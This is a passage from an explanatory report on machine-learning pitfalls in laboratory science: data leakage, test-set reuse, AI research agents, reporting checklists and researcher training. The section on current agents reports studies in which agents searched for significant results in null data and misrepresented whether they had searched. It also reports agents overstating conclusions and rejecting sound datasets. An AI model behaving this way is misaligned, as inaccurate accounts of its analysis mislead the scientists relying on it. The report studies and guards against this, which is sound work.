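Choosing by test score inflates the score, as in the earlier example of ten equally good models. Because the reversal is artificial, the experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much choosing this way inflates a typical result.

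The systems also ran on language models that are now old. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cautions that most published tests of research agents used older models, and that any limit they find applies to the combination of a model and the program that runs it. Here the program is probably the larger part of the problem, because both systems include test scores in the information used to rank experiments, and would still do so with a better model.

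### What current agents get wrong

Current agents will report an effect in data that contain none if the request encourages it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid analysis would produce a significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% of cases, about the rate you would get by running 15 independent tests and reporting the best one. GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88% of cases, about the rate for 41 tests.

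That request invites a search, so these rates do not apply to an agent with a single fixed question. Agents also differ. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On another dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. So an agent's assurance that it has not searched for a good result is weak evidence. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

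Agents do better when they are given exact instructions. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, once with a step-by-step protocol and once with only the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 55 of the tasks with the protocol, and its average score fell from 0.994 to 0.949 without it. The average drop was 0.09 for the 11 commercial models and 0.38 for the eight open-weight models, which a laboratory might prefer because it can run them on its own computers. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which accepted only one answer and could penalise a defensible alternative.

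Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents draw the right conclusions. Using raw tables from a large Alzheimer's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged 36 claims as supported, contradicted or undetermined, and repeated the task three times in total. In every run, the agent's code reproduced its reported numbers and passed the checks for data-processing errors. But each agent disagreed with the experts in 29 of its 108 judgements (27%). Neither ever called a supported claim contradicted or the reverse. Claude was more often too certain (18 of its 29 errors), while GPT-6 Astra was more often too cautious (22 of 29).

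One claim was that people whose brain scans worsen faster also decline faster mentally. When Zhong and colleagues redrew the participants at random, only 68% of the repeats supported the claim, so the experts called it undetermined. Claude classified it as supported in all three runs. In one run it cited the fact that 94% of its variants of the analysis were significant, although its interval for the effect included zero. All the variants used the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence that other people would show the same pattern. The experts' answers also involve judgement, and all the claims concern one group of patients, so the 27% may not hold elsewhere.

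Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, tested eight models on biological data with planted faults. In one task, the agent had to find the stretches of DNA that carry a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting looks for narrow peaks, but this mark covers broad regions. With the default, the software runs normally and returns a complete-looking result that breaks up the regions and underestimates their total length. The agents earned perfect scores in 61% of the tests of data quality, but in only 34% of the tests of analysis. (The eight models include GPT-4.1, a much older one that scored far below the rest.)

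The agents often noticed a problem but still overstated the result. In 425 evaluations of faulty analyses, the agent got full marks for recognising the problem, but in 126 of these it got only half marks for reflecting it in the conclusion. The agents also raised many false alarms. Huang and colleagues gave each model eight sound datasets, and the models accepted the data in only 19 of the 64 cases. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight datasets, and GPT-6 Astra accepted one. The ranking is uncertain with so few datasets per model, but an agent's warning needs checking as much as its approval does.

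### Using language models to find the errors

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four faults. For each fault, they collected 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half of them with the fault, and inserted the rarer faults by hand. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 46% to 80%, probably because the code shows which data the program used for training.

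Even with logs and code, the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 78% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound examples. If 10 of 100 real analyses had a fault, it would flag about eight of those and 27 of the sound ones, so fewer than one warning in four would be correct. A newer model would probably do better than this one from 2025, but the auditor was told which fault to look for, which makes the task easier than a real audit. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports another evaluation, in which language models used as judges were less than 55% accurate and did worst at verifying evidence.

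Narrower questions can work better. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that prompts a small language model with 66 fixed questions about a Python file, such as whether the code calculates averages for scaling before it splits the data. The program runs on a single graphics card and takes one to two and a half minutes per file.

| Code and type of error | Share of errors found | Share of warnings that were right |
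|---|---|---|
| Public notebooks, leakage in preprocessing | 100% | 65% |
| Public notebooks, repeated use of the test set | 18% | 80% |
| Public notebooks, overlap between training and test data | 0% | – |
| Code from 38 papers, most serious warnings only | – | 24% |
| Code from 35 further papers, all warnings | – | 54% |

People had labelled the errors in the notebooks, but another language model judged the warnings for the papers, so the figures for the papers are less certain. The percentages describe the warnings, not how many error-free files trigger one. The program found every case of leakage in preprocessing, which is often harmless, but missed most cases of repeated use of the test set, a fault in both of Luo and colleagues' systems. Samsonau notes that conventional programs, which trace data through the code without a language model, are more precise for the few kinds of leakage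 they cover.

A language model can sometimes find a flaw from the paper alone. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a published study on recognising gestures from a drone. Six people had performed the gestures, and the researchers had put 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set, apparently without keeping each person's samples in a single set. The researchers reported 99% accuracy. All six models concluded that the same people were in both sets and that the score was too high. One also pointed out that the researchers had kept the version of their classifier with the best test accuracy.

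Varga asked the models directly about leakage and included no sound paper in the test, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If a model flags every flawed paper but also 70% of sound ones, roughly the rate at which Huang and colleagues' agents failed to accept sound data, a warning raises the odds of a flaw by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The biologist can roughly estimate the model's false-alarm rate by giving it a few analyses that a specialist has checked. The six models' reports also contained errors. Two of them gave different totals for the number of samples in the study, 8,869 and 9,669.

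### How much researchers check

Most researchers check AI-written code informally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts from 2025 of a programming task they had done with AI. In 53% of the accounts, the researcher mentioned running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Researchers may have done more checks than they wrote down, but their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described. Running the code reveals crashes, but none of the errors in this section would cause a crash.

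Better checks take time, and AI is already shifting researchers' time from analysis to later stages of research. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, conclude that the bottleneck is shifting to experiments and validation. In the drug study, an agent can run many more analyses but can't add dishes, so dishes that no analysis has used become the scarce resource.

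### Supervising an agent's analysis

The biologist should write down the main decisions before the agent starts. For the 24 dishes grown over four weeks, the plan might be to keep the fourth week's images for the test, compare corrected counts per dish, and score the fine-tuned model by r(t)/r(c), the share of nuclei it finds in treated dishes divided by the share it finds in untreated dishes. The plan should also say when to reject an image. The biologist then includes the plan in the agent's instructions, which *NIBench* found also makes the agent more reliable. A fixed plan makes the analysis less flexible, but if the agent finds something interesting outside it, the biologist can report the finding as a lead and test it on new dishes.

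The biologist should keep the test answers on a computer the agent can't access, which is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to look. Zhong and colleagues hid the answers and the scoring code from their agents and made the data files read-only. The biologist can do the same, ask the agent for finished code, and run it once on the test images. The biologist can also give the image files coded names and withhold the key, so that the agent doesn't know which dishes received the drug. The agent then can't choose a threshold to make the drug look effective, unless the drug changes the cells so visibly that the agent can guess which dishes were treated.

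Logs should include every request, every version of the code and every result, including those the agent abandoned. The quickest check is to compare the number of images analysed with the number supplied, which would expose undisclosed subsampling like that found by Luo and colleagues. The biologist can then count the comparisons the agent tried and look for exclusions it added after seeing a result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a team that now audits finished sessions in this way. The person giving the instructions can also be the source of the problem, as when one user asked the agent to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date".

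If the agent has to know the treatments, the biologist can test it on data with no effect by shuffling the labels "treated" and "untreated" among the dishes within each week and giving the agent the usual request. In 20 fresh sessions with different shuffles, about one should give a significant result. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, and would suggest that the agent is searching for significant results. Even no significant results in 20 sessions would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%.

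An agent that never finds an effect would pass that test, so it also needs a test on data with a known effect. The two dishes seeded with 10,000 and 8,000 cells, described in the section on reference sets, should give a ratio of 0.8. To test whether the agent notices faults, the biologist can make one day's images ten times brighter, or copy some training images into a practice test set. A second agent session should receive the same data without the fault, to check whether the agent also reports faults that aren't there. The biologist should read the agent's conclusion as well as its warnings, because the agents in *DISCERN* often recognised a problem but still drew too strong a conclusion.

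Finally, the biologist should repeat the analysis from scratch. Rerunning the saved code on a clean computer shows only that the numbers are reproducible. All of Zhong and colleagues' runs passed that check, but more than a quarter of the conclusions were wrong. A stricter test is to give the written plan to a new session, preferably with a different model, without the earlier code or results. If the two answers differ, the plan may be too vague. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published social-science results and found that most errors came from gaps in the papers' descriptions of their methods rather than from the agents. Agreement is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake, as Claude did when it gave the same overconfident answer about brain scans three times.

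If the agent chose the analysis after seeing the results, repetition can also correct the p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, run it again on many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run the original analysis on each subsample to see where it looks at least as favourable as it did at first. Then

λ = share of favourable subsamples where the agent chooses the analysis / share of all subsamples where it does

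and the corrected p-value is roughly λ × p. If the agent chooses the analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples and 30% of all subsamples, λ is 2, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%. It requires many runs and an agent that behaves consistently, and it covers only the agent's choices. If the biologist rewords the request after a disappointing result, replaying the agent can't correct for that.

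## Reporting and reviewing a study that used machine learning

If the biologist writes only "We counted the nuclei with Cellpose", readers can't tell which version the biologist used or whether it detected treated and untreated nuclei equally well. They have to take the result on trust, even if the biologist did every check described so far.

### What a reader needs to know

A paper should first identify the exact software used. Laine and colleagues recommend giving the version of the model and of the program that ran it, or the download date if there is no version number. The program matters because it may process the images before or after the model does. If the biologist fine-tuned the model, readers also need the training images, their marks and the resulting model, ideally from a public repository.

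Readers then need the number of independent units, which in the drug study is 24 dishes, however many nuclei they contain. The biologist should also report which dishes were used for training and which for testing, who marked the images in the reference set, how often the annotators disagreed, and whether they knew which treatment each dish had received.

The paper should report the tool's scores separately for treated and untreated dishes, next to the baseline's scores on the same dishes. Laine and colleagues also ask authors to explain why they considered a score good enough. In the drug study, the biologist would explain that a false effect of 5% was acceptable. The paper should also report the results of negative controls and the number of images rejected from each group.

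In *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses*, Schmied, Nelson and colleagues (2023) ask authors to process all the images they compare in the same way. They also advise measuring brightness before rotating an image, because rotating it by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees changes the pixel values. If an image has gone through denoising software, authors may need to mention this in the figure legend.

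Readers can't rely on a promise to share data on request. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 papers that made this promise, in which the data were not shared for 1,669 (93%). If the data are confidential, authors can publish an artificial dataset with similar properties so that others can at least run the code.

### Five standards compared

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets, in which authors argue point by point that their study has no data leakage. REFORMS is broader, and 19 researchers from several fields agreed on its contents. DOME (Data, Optimization, Model, Evaluation) comes from ELIXIR, the European infrastructure for biological data. *DOME Registry* (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of completed DOME reports. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for judging other people's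 studies rather than reporting one's own.

| Standard | For whom | What it asks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model info sheets | Authors who base a scientific claim on a model's predictions | Arguments that no leakage occurred | Covers only leakage |
| REFORMS | Authors, referees and journals in any field | 32 items, from the population the claim is about to the contexts where it may fail | Less useful where an experiment can easily test the result |
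| DOME | Authors, referees and journals in biology | Questions about the data, training, model and evaluation | Covers only supervised learning |
| PROBAST+AI | Anyone judging a model that predicts a health outcome | 16 questions on how the developers built the model and 18 on how they tested it | Covers only healthcare |
| Image-analysis checklists | Authors and readers of light-microscopy studies | The software, settings, model and example data, at a minimal, recommended or ideal level | Leave out the design of the experiment |

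Schmied and colleagues' image-analysis checklist and REFORMS fit the drug study best. The checklist's minimal level is enough for a pretrained model used unchanged, but a fine-tuned model needs the recommended level, which includes all the training and test data and the training code. For the protein measurements, *Interpretation of the DOME Recommendations for Machine Learning in Proteomics and Metabolomics* adapts DOME's general questions to mass spectrometry.

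None of the 32 items in REFORMS explicitly covers negative controls or separate scores for each experimental condition. A biologist could therefore answer every item conscientiously without anyone noticing that the tool misses more treated nuclei than untreated ones.

The DOME registry scores each report by dividing the number of valid answers by the number of questions. The software counts a field as skipped if it is empty or contains "No", so a truthful "No" lowers the score. A full description of a bad data split still raises it. Attafi and colleagues call the score preliminary, and it isn't suitable for ranking studies by quality.

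### Three items answered badly and well

The table shows how the biologist might answer three REFORMS items, using invented results for the 24 dishes grown over four weeks.

| Item | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3a. Source of the ground truth | "Experts annotated the images." | "Two people marked the nuclei in 120 patches from long exposures of all 24 dishes. They did not know the treatment or see the model's output. They disagreed on 7% of nuclei, and a third person decided those. The archive contains each person's marks." |
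| 5f. Appropriate baselines | "The model outperformed traditional methods." | "We tuned a brightness threshold on the same 18 dishes that we used to train the model. In the six test dishes, the threshold found 94% of untreated nuclei and 78% of treated ones. The model found 96% and 94%." |
| 6b. Related samples in training and test data | "We randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing." | "Dishes from the same week resemble each other, so we trained on weeks 1 to 3 and tested on week 4. We cut the images into patches after the split. A file lists the dishes in each set." |

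The poor answer to 6b is the most useful of the three poor answers, because it shows that images of the same dish were probably in both the training and test sets. The other two are too vague to be shown wrong. A reader can calculate from the better answer to 5f that the ratio of treated to untreated nuclei found is 0.83 for the threshold and 0.98 for the model. The better answers also include details that a critic could object to, such as the test covering only one week.

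### How often authors use the standards

Few journals in the fields studied require reporting guidelines for AI studies. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, read the instructions for authors of 100 journals. Of these, 79 required authors to disclose their use of AI tools, but only one required a reporting guideline for AI studies, and that guideline was for clinical trials. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* also found that one in 100 journals required such a guideline. Both fields are medical, so practice in biology and chemistry may differ.

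Most authors leave a lot out when they aren't required to report it. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer research, found that 48 of 56 studies followed no reporting guideline. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, also from 2025, checked 325 studies against CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging. On average, the studies reported 19.8 of the 38 points on methods, or 52%.

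Another common standard is TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for models that predict health outcomes. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine-learning studies met 28% of its items on average, while studies with conventional statistics met 38% of the items in the older TRIPOD. Because the checklists differ, the gap doesn't prove that machine-learning authors are more careless.

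All such percentages depend heavily on who does the scoring. For *MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours*, a November 2026 review, five people scored the same study with the same checklist, and their results ranged from 46% to 82%. Their results for a second study ranged from 50% to 94%. The team then agreed on common scoring rules. The review also found that no study it covered gave access to its code, which takes little judgement to determine.

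### Whether checklists improve anything

Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI appeared with 308 from the 18 months after. The share that gave a confidence interval or similar measure went from 18.7% to 16.6%. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, but this could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of about 16.

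This is weak evidence against checklists. The guideline was voluntary, Singh worked alone and scored only abstracts, and many of the later authors had probably finished their studies before the guideline existed.

About half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, came with code and data. After the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose above 75%, although sharing remained optional. But *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which followed five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, found that most of the improvement in documentation had begun before the checklists. Only 15 of the 35 trends it measured (seven kinds of information at each conference) were steeper afterwards. Some trends may have flattened because the rates were already high, but the rise at NeurIPS could also have been part of a trend that began before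 the checklist.

All of these studies measure what authors wrote down or shared. None compares the number of errors in papers with and without a checklist, and no such comparison seems to have been published. **Whether checklists reduce errors is therefore unknown.**

The amount of work a trial would take may explain this. Van de Mortel and van Wingen suspected leakage in 45% of MRI studies of depression. If a field had that rate and a checklist lowered it to 30%, a trial would need about 160 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and someone would have to examine the code of every paper. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

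Some indirect evidence suggests that detailed reporting helps readers find errors after publication. Van de Mortel and van Wingen identified suspect studies from the descriptions of methods in the papers. However, nobody could have found the errors in the civil-war papers just by reading those papers. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan state that model info sheets would have exposed every one of these errors, but they already knew where the errors were when they made that judgement.

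### A complete checklist for an unsound study

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who fabricated results can fill in the REFORMS checklist as easily as anyone else. Honest researchers can also give wrong answers. For example, a biologist who doesn't know that a program split image tiles at random may answer that the training and test images were separate.

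Sharing data and code may not be enough to let others confirm a result. Schätz and Sugawara (2026), in *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics*, tried to rerun a 2022 study that predicted whether skin cells would divide. The study met the minimal requirements for sharing data and code in checklists that Schmied and colleagues published later. Schätz and Sugawara had to work out which software packages were missing and install old versions of others. The code then ran without errors, but its documentation didn't describe the expected output, so they couldn't tell whether they had reproduced the results.

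Defenders of checklists reply that a specific statement can be checked. Anyone can test the claim that no dish is in both sets by comparing two lists, but they can't test "we validated the model carefully". *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system built on this idea. Authors fill in a checklist with one row for every figure or table of results, and an AI agent uses it to run their code. In one example, the code ran but its output didn't match the paper, and the agent linked the mismatch to the checklist answer it contradicted.

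Publishing the checklist answers also helps, because others can then check them. The organisers of EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, made the authors' checklists public, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined 3,124 of them for weak justifications and contradictory answers.

The reply is convincing for honest mistakes, if the data and code are available and somebody looks at them. It is much weaker for fraud, because code run on invented data will reproduce the invented result. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, written by the checklist's creators, calls a checklist "far from enough".

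### Questions for a referee

A referee who has never trained a model can still judge much of a study that used machine learning, because many of the decisive questions are about the experiment. If the paper leaves one of these questions unanswered, the referee has a reason to ask the authors, but not proof of an error. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, did not give full PROBAST+AI ratings because they would mostly have reflected what authors left out.

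Each question below comes with an answer that should raise doubt, and the reason.

1. What is the claim, and which samples should it apply to? *"The model reached 95% accuracy."* This describes the software and makes no claim about the cells.
2. How many independent dishes, patients or batches are there? *"We analysed 12,000 nuclei."* They could all come from six dishes.
3. Did the groups differ in anything besides the treatment, such as the day or the microscope? *"We removed batch effects with software."* If each group had its own day, no software can separate the day from the drug.
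4. Which model and version did you use, and what did its developers train it on? *"We used the latest version."* The latest version changes, and the training data may not have included such samples.
5. Who supplied the trusted answers? *"An expert corrected the tool's outlines."* The test then partly compares the tool with itself.
6. How did you divide the data, and when? *"We normalised the images, selected the best features and split the images at random."* Information from the test images has probably reached the model.
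7. How well did the tool work in each condition? *"The average F1 score was 0.95."* A tool with that score can still create a false difference between the groups.
8. Which simple method did you try on the same data? *"Deep learning is known to perform better."* It may not do so on these samples.
9. How many models, settings and analyses did you try? *"We report the model with the best test score."* Choosing by test score inflates the score. If an agent did the analysis, its logs should contain the number of attempts.
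10. Which images did you exclude from each group, and when did you set the rule? *"We removed poor-quality images."* The rule may have removed more treated images, or come after the authors saw the result.
11. What did the analysis find when there was nothing to find, for example with shuffled labels or empty images? *"We saw no need for this, because the accuracy was so high."* Leakage also produces high accuracy.
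12. Does the error bar include the tool's own errors? *"The error is tiny because we measured so many nuclei."* More measurements don't remove a systematic error.
13. Can someone outside your group rerun the analysis today? *"Data and code are available on reasonable request."* Most authors who promise this don't deliver.

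## Training scientists, designing safer tools and sharing the work

A referee can ask good questions about a study without having trained a model, but the biologist who did the study has to know how to answer them. Many scientists never took a course that covered this. In a 2021 survey of 334 early-career researchers in particle physics, 71% used open-source software in their work on instruments, and 70% reported no training for it. In *Results of the analysis of a survey for young scientists on training quality*, Borca, Jiménez Peña and colleagues (2026) cite these figures as the reason for a new survey on training in software and machine learning, which reached 174 people. The 2021 figures cover all kinds of software, so they don't show how many of the untrained physicists were using machine learning.

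### What the surveys measured

Newer surveys cover AI directly, but mostly chatbots. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports on 322 members of APPAM, an association of public policy researchers. Of these, 80% had taught themselves to use AI tools, 43% had learned from colleagues, and 16% had received training from their university or employer (people could learn in more than one way). One in five felt very confident using AI effectively.

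Field epidemiologists, who investigate disease outbreaks, gave similar answers. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* describes a survey of 105 of them in Canada, Europe and the United States. Two thirds used AI at work, mostly ChatGPT, and mostly to write or fix code. Only one in five had received any AI training, even informal. Yet just 4% of the users felt uncomfortable with AI, so being comfortable with a tool is weak evidence of having been trained to use it.

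The largest of these surveys, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025), covers 6,215 researchers at two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. It also tested their prompting skills. The researchers saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. The survey team ran each prompt ten times and counted it as successful if at least one reply named the phenomenon or suggested uploading the picture. Only 21% of the researchers succeeded. Those with training in prompting and AI did much better, but people who sign up for such training may be more skilled to begin with. The survey dates from June 2024, and clumsy prompts probably work better with current models.

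Writing a good prompt is a different skill from noticing that a cell-finding tool misses dim nuclei. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predicting, generating and classifying data in their own field. We can therefore learn something from surveys about chatbots about scientists who use them to write analysis code, but very little about users of Cellpose or DIA-NN.

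The best survey of laboratory users is an older one, from 2022. In *Bridging Imaging Users to Imaging Analysis* (2023), Sivagurunathan, Marcotti and colleagues report responses from 493 people, nearly all life scientists. About three quarters had attended an image-analysis event or considered it, but only about a quarter had attended "some" or "many". These figures probably overstate microscopists' training, because the organisers found respondents through imaging conferences, mailing lists and an image-analysis forum, and more than a quarter of the respondents ran or staffed a shared facility. Students and postdocs, who do much of the daily analysis in many laboratories, made up less than 40%.

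### Courses, tutorials and drop-in help

The microscopists in the 2022 survey liked workshops where they could practise with several tools and question experts. They also liked written tutorials, whatever their computing skill. Those with little computing skill also wanted videos and office hours, which are set times for bringing a specific problem to an expert. Office hours were the only format in which interest had grown since a similar survey in 2020. That makes sense for noisy data, because a biologist can't learn from a general tutorial whether the grey smudges in a particular image are nuclei.

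The Global BioImage Analysts' Society (GloBIAS) offers online seminars, drop-in consultations, in-person workshops, a database of training materials and model training schools, including a Data Carpentries workshop (Corbat, Walther and colleagues, *GloBIAS*, 2025). Carpentries workshops usually last two days and teach researchers basic coding and data handling. That is enough time to learn to run a tool and split images by dish, but probably not to learn why an estimate with a narrow error bar can still be wrong.

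The evidence that courses work comes mostly from students' reports about themselves. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that students' average confidence rating for using AI tools responsibly rose from 3.20 before the course to 4.23 after it, about 1.3 standard deviations. But confidence is a poor measure of skill. The volunteers who outlined objects in cloudy water were no more accurate when they felt sure. If a course raises confidence more than skill, its graduates may check their results less than they did before.

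No study seems to have measured whether a course reduces errors in later analyses, although one would be fairly easy to run. The organisers could choose at random which applicants take the course now and which take it next term. After the first group's course, both groups would analyse the same practice images with a hidden fault, such as copies of training images in the test set. If 40% of untrained people and 60% of trained people would find the fault, the study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few single courses are that large, so the organisers of several courses would have to work together.

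### Software that blocks errors

A program can also prevent some errors without teaching anybody anything. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, describes software for Python and R that stops with an error message when the user tries to do something that would leak data. It has eight basic commands, and four of them do most of the work:

- *Split* divides a table of data into training, validation and test sets, and registers each set by a fingerprint of its contents.
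- *Fit* trains a model. It accepts registered training and validation data and rejects everything else.
- *Evaluate* scores a model on the validation data, as often as the user likes.
- *Assess* scores the final model on the test data. It works once, and a second attempt on the same test set fails.

Scikit-learn, a standard Python library, lets a user score ten models on the test set and report the best. Other programs can find such mistakes in finished code, but the user has to run them and act on the warnings. Roth's software blocks the mistake while the analysis is running, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

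The protection has gaps, most of which Roth acknowledges. It lasts for only one session and one split, so a user who restarts the program and splits the data again can still test ten times and report the best result. The software also can't detect what users did to the data before the split. The researchers who picked out variables using all of their depression patients could still have made that mistake and then loaded the reduced table.

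The software would also allow the most damaging leak in this field unless the user knew how to prevent it. One command keeps all the rows from each patient or dish together, but the user has to choose it and specify which column identifies the patient or dish. The ordinary command splits brain slices at random, even when they come from the same patient, and gives no error message.

A strict limit can also hinder honest work. Suppose the biologist runs the final test and then discovers that two dishes had swapped labels. Repeating the test with the right labels is legitimate, but if the software blocks it, the obvious workaround is to start a new session, which leaves no record of the first attempt. It might be better to allow the repeat and print the number of attempts next to the score.

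The software handles tables, not images, and Roth has yet to test whether it reduces errors in code that people write. But the idea would suit a cell-counting program. The program could require the dish and treatment of every image before fine-tuning, prevent images of one dish from appearing in both the training and test sets, and always show the share of nuclei found in each treatment group instead of a single average. The biologist would then see the unequal detection rates without having to know to look for them.

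### Working with a specialist

A biologist can also leave part of the work to someone who knows the methods. In microscopy, this is often a bioimage analyst, who specializes in measuring things in biological images. The best time to ask for help is before taking any images, as some respondents in Sivagurunathan and colleagues' survey advised. For example, if the plan is to image treated dishes on Monday and untreated ones on Tuesday, an analyst can suggest imaging some of each on both days. Once the images have been taken as planned, the effect of the treatment can't be reliably separated from differences between the days.

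There are too few specialists to meet demand. The AI4Life project, for example, could support only a small share of the microscopy projects that applied. The profession is also insecure, with only about 60% of the 291 respondents to the 2024 GloBIAS survey holding a permanent position. Corbat and colleagues add that bioimage analysis has no academic degree or defined career path, and that most analysts trained in another field and taught themselves the skills. People can evidently become experts this way, but these analysts made it their job, and a biologist with a deadline usually doesn't have the time to do the same.

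Collaboration can be difficult because the two sides have different goals. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that domain scientists want to understand a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, while machine-learning researchers want accurate predictions on a benchmark. In the drug study, a machine-learning specialist might raise the average score with a model that improves only on untreated dishes, which would distort the biologist's comparison of treated and untreated dishes. To prevent this, the two should agree at the start on how far the detection rates in the two groups may differ.

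Differences in vocabulary also cause problems. Biologists usually take validating a result to mean confirming it with another experiment, but machine-learning researchers may only mean scoring a model on the validation set, so a "validated" model may never have been properly tested. Channing and Ghosh also point out that universities give little credit for preparing data when they hire and promote people, although a good dataset can remain useful for decades after the models trained on it are obsolete. A biologist who spends a month marking nuclei for someone else's model may get little recognition for it, so it helps to agree on authorship early.

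Channing and Ghosh base these arguments on experience and other people's studies, and did not measure how often collaborations fail or why. They think scientists need training as well as collaborators. They want science students to learn machine learning as they now learn statistics, because people who know nothing of each other's field can't tell what the other could contribute. Chatbots could help or hinder work across fields. Some of the research Channing and Ghosh cite suggests that AI tools make it easier to enter a new field, and some suggests that people who use language models collaborate less widely.

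### Earning trust in a tool

Whoever does the analysis needs a good reason to trust the tool. Shared test datasets help because everyone can score their tools on the same images, but once the answers are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Blind challenges avoid this by withholding the answers until teams have submitted their predictions. The best known is CASP, a recurring contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published, then compare the teams' predictions with the experimental structures. Channing and Ghosh credit CASP's clear definition of the problem and consistent scoring with preparing the ground for AlphaFold, the model whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

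A tool that does well in a blind challenge can be trusted only on samples like those in the challenge, as the autism contest showed. The biologist still has to test it on the study's own dishes.

Papers can also look trustworthy without giving much evidence that their predictions are right. Amirian and colleagues scored 63 papers on machine learning in materials science for seven properties, including whether the model tolerates noise and whether others can inspect it. The median score was five out of seven. But they gave points for addressing a property, judging by what each paper seemed intended to do, so a high score doesn't mean that the model works.

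In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) studied how researchers decide what to trust in practice. Fifteen researchers, most of them doctoral students, thought aloud for 60 to 90 minutes while they used AI tools to search and summarise the literature. For 11 of them, trust never became settled, and they had to keep rebuilding it by checking. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, often more than once. All 15 also relied on indirect signs of quality, such as whether they knew a paper's authors.

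The study is small and concerns papers, not measurements, but one participant judged some data by comparing the number of points and the error bars in a plot with those from earlier projects. Such a comparison can reveal an extreme result, but it would miss the error caused by a drug that dims the stain, because a 16% fall in cell number looks like an ordinary finding.

Usage records give a rough idea of how often scientists question an answer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking the program to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The records don't include checks that scientists made outside the chat,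 and asking a chatbot to check its own answer is weak verification. All three authors work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The biologist can estimate how often a measuring tool fails instead of relying on a general feeling of trust. If 60 randomly chosen images all pass a hand check, the tool probably fails on less than 5% of images (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This estimate applies only to the software version, stain and mix of treatments used in the check. After a software update, the biologist can rerun the same 60 images in a few minutes because the hand counts already exist, but a change of stain requires hand counts on new images.

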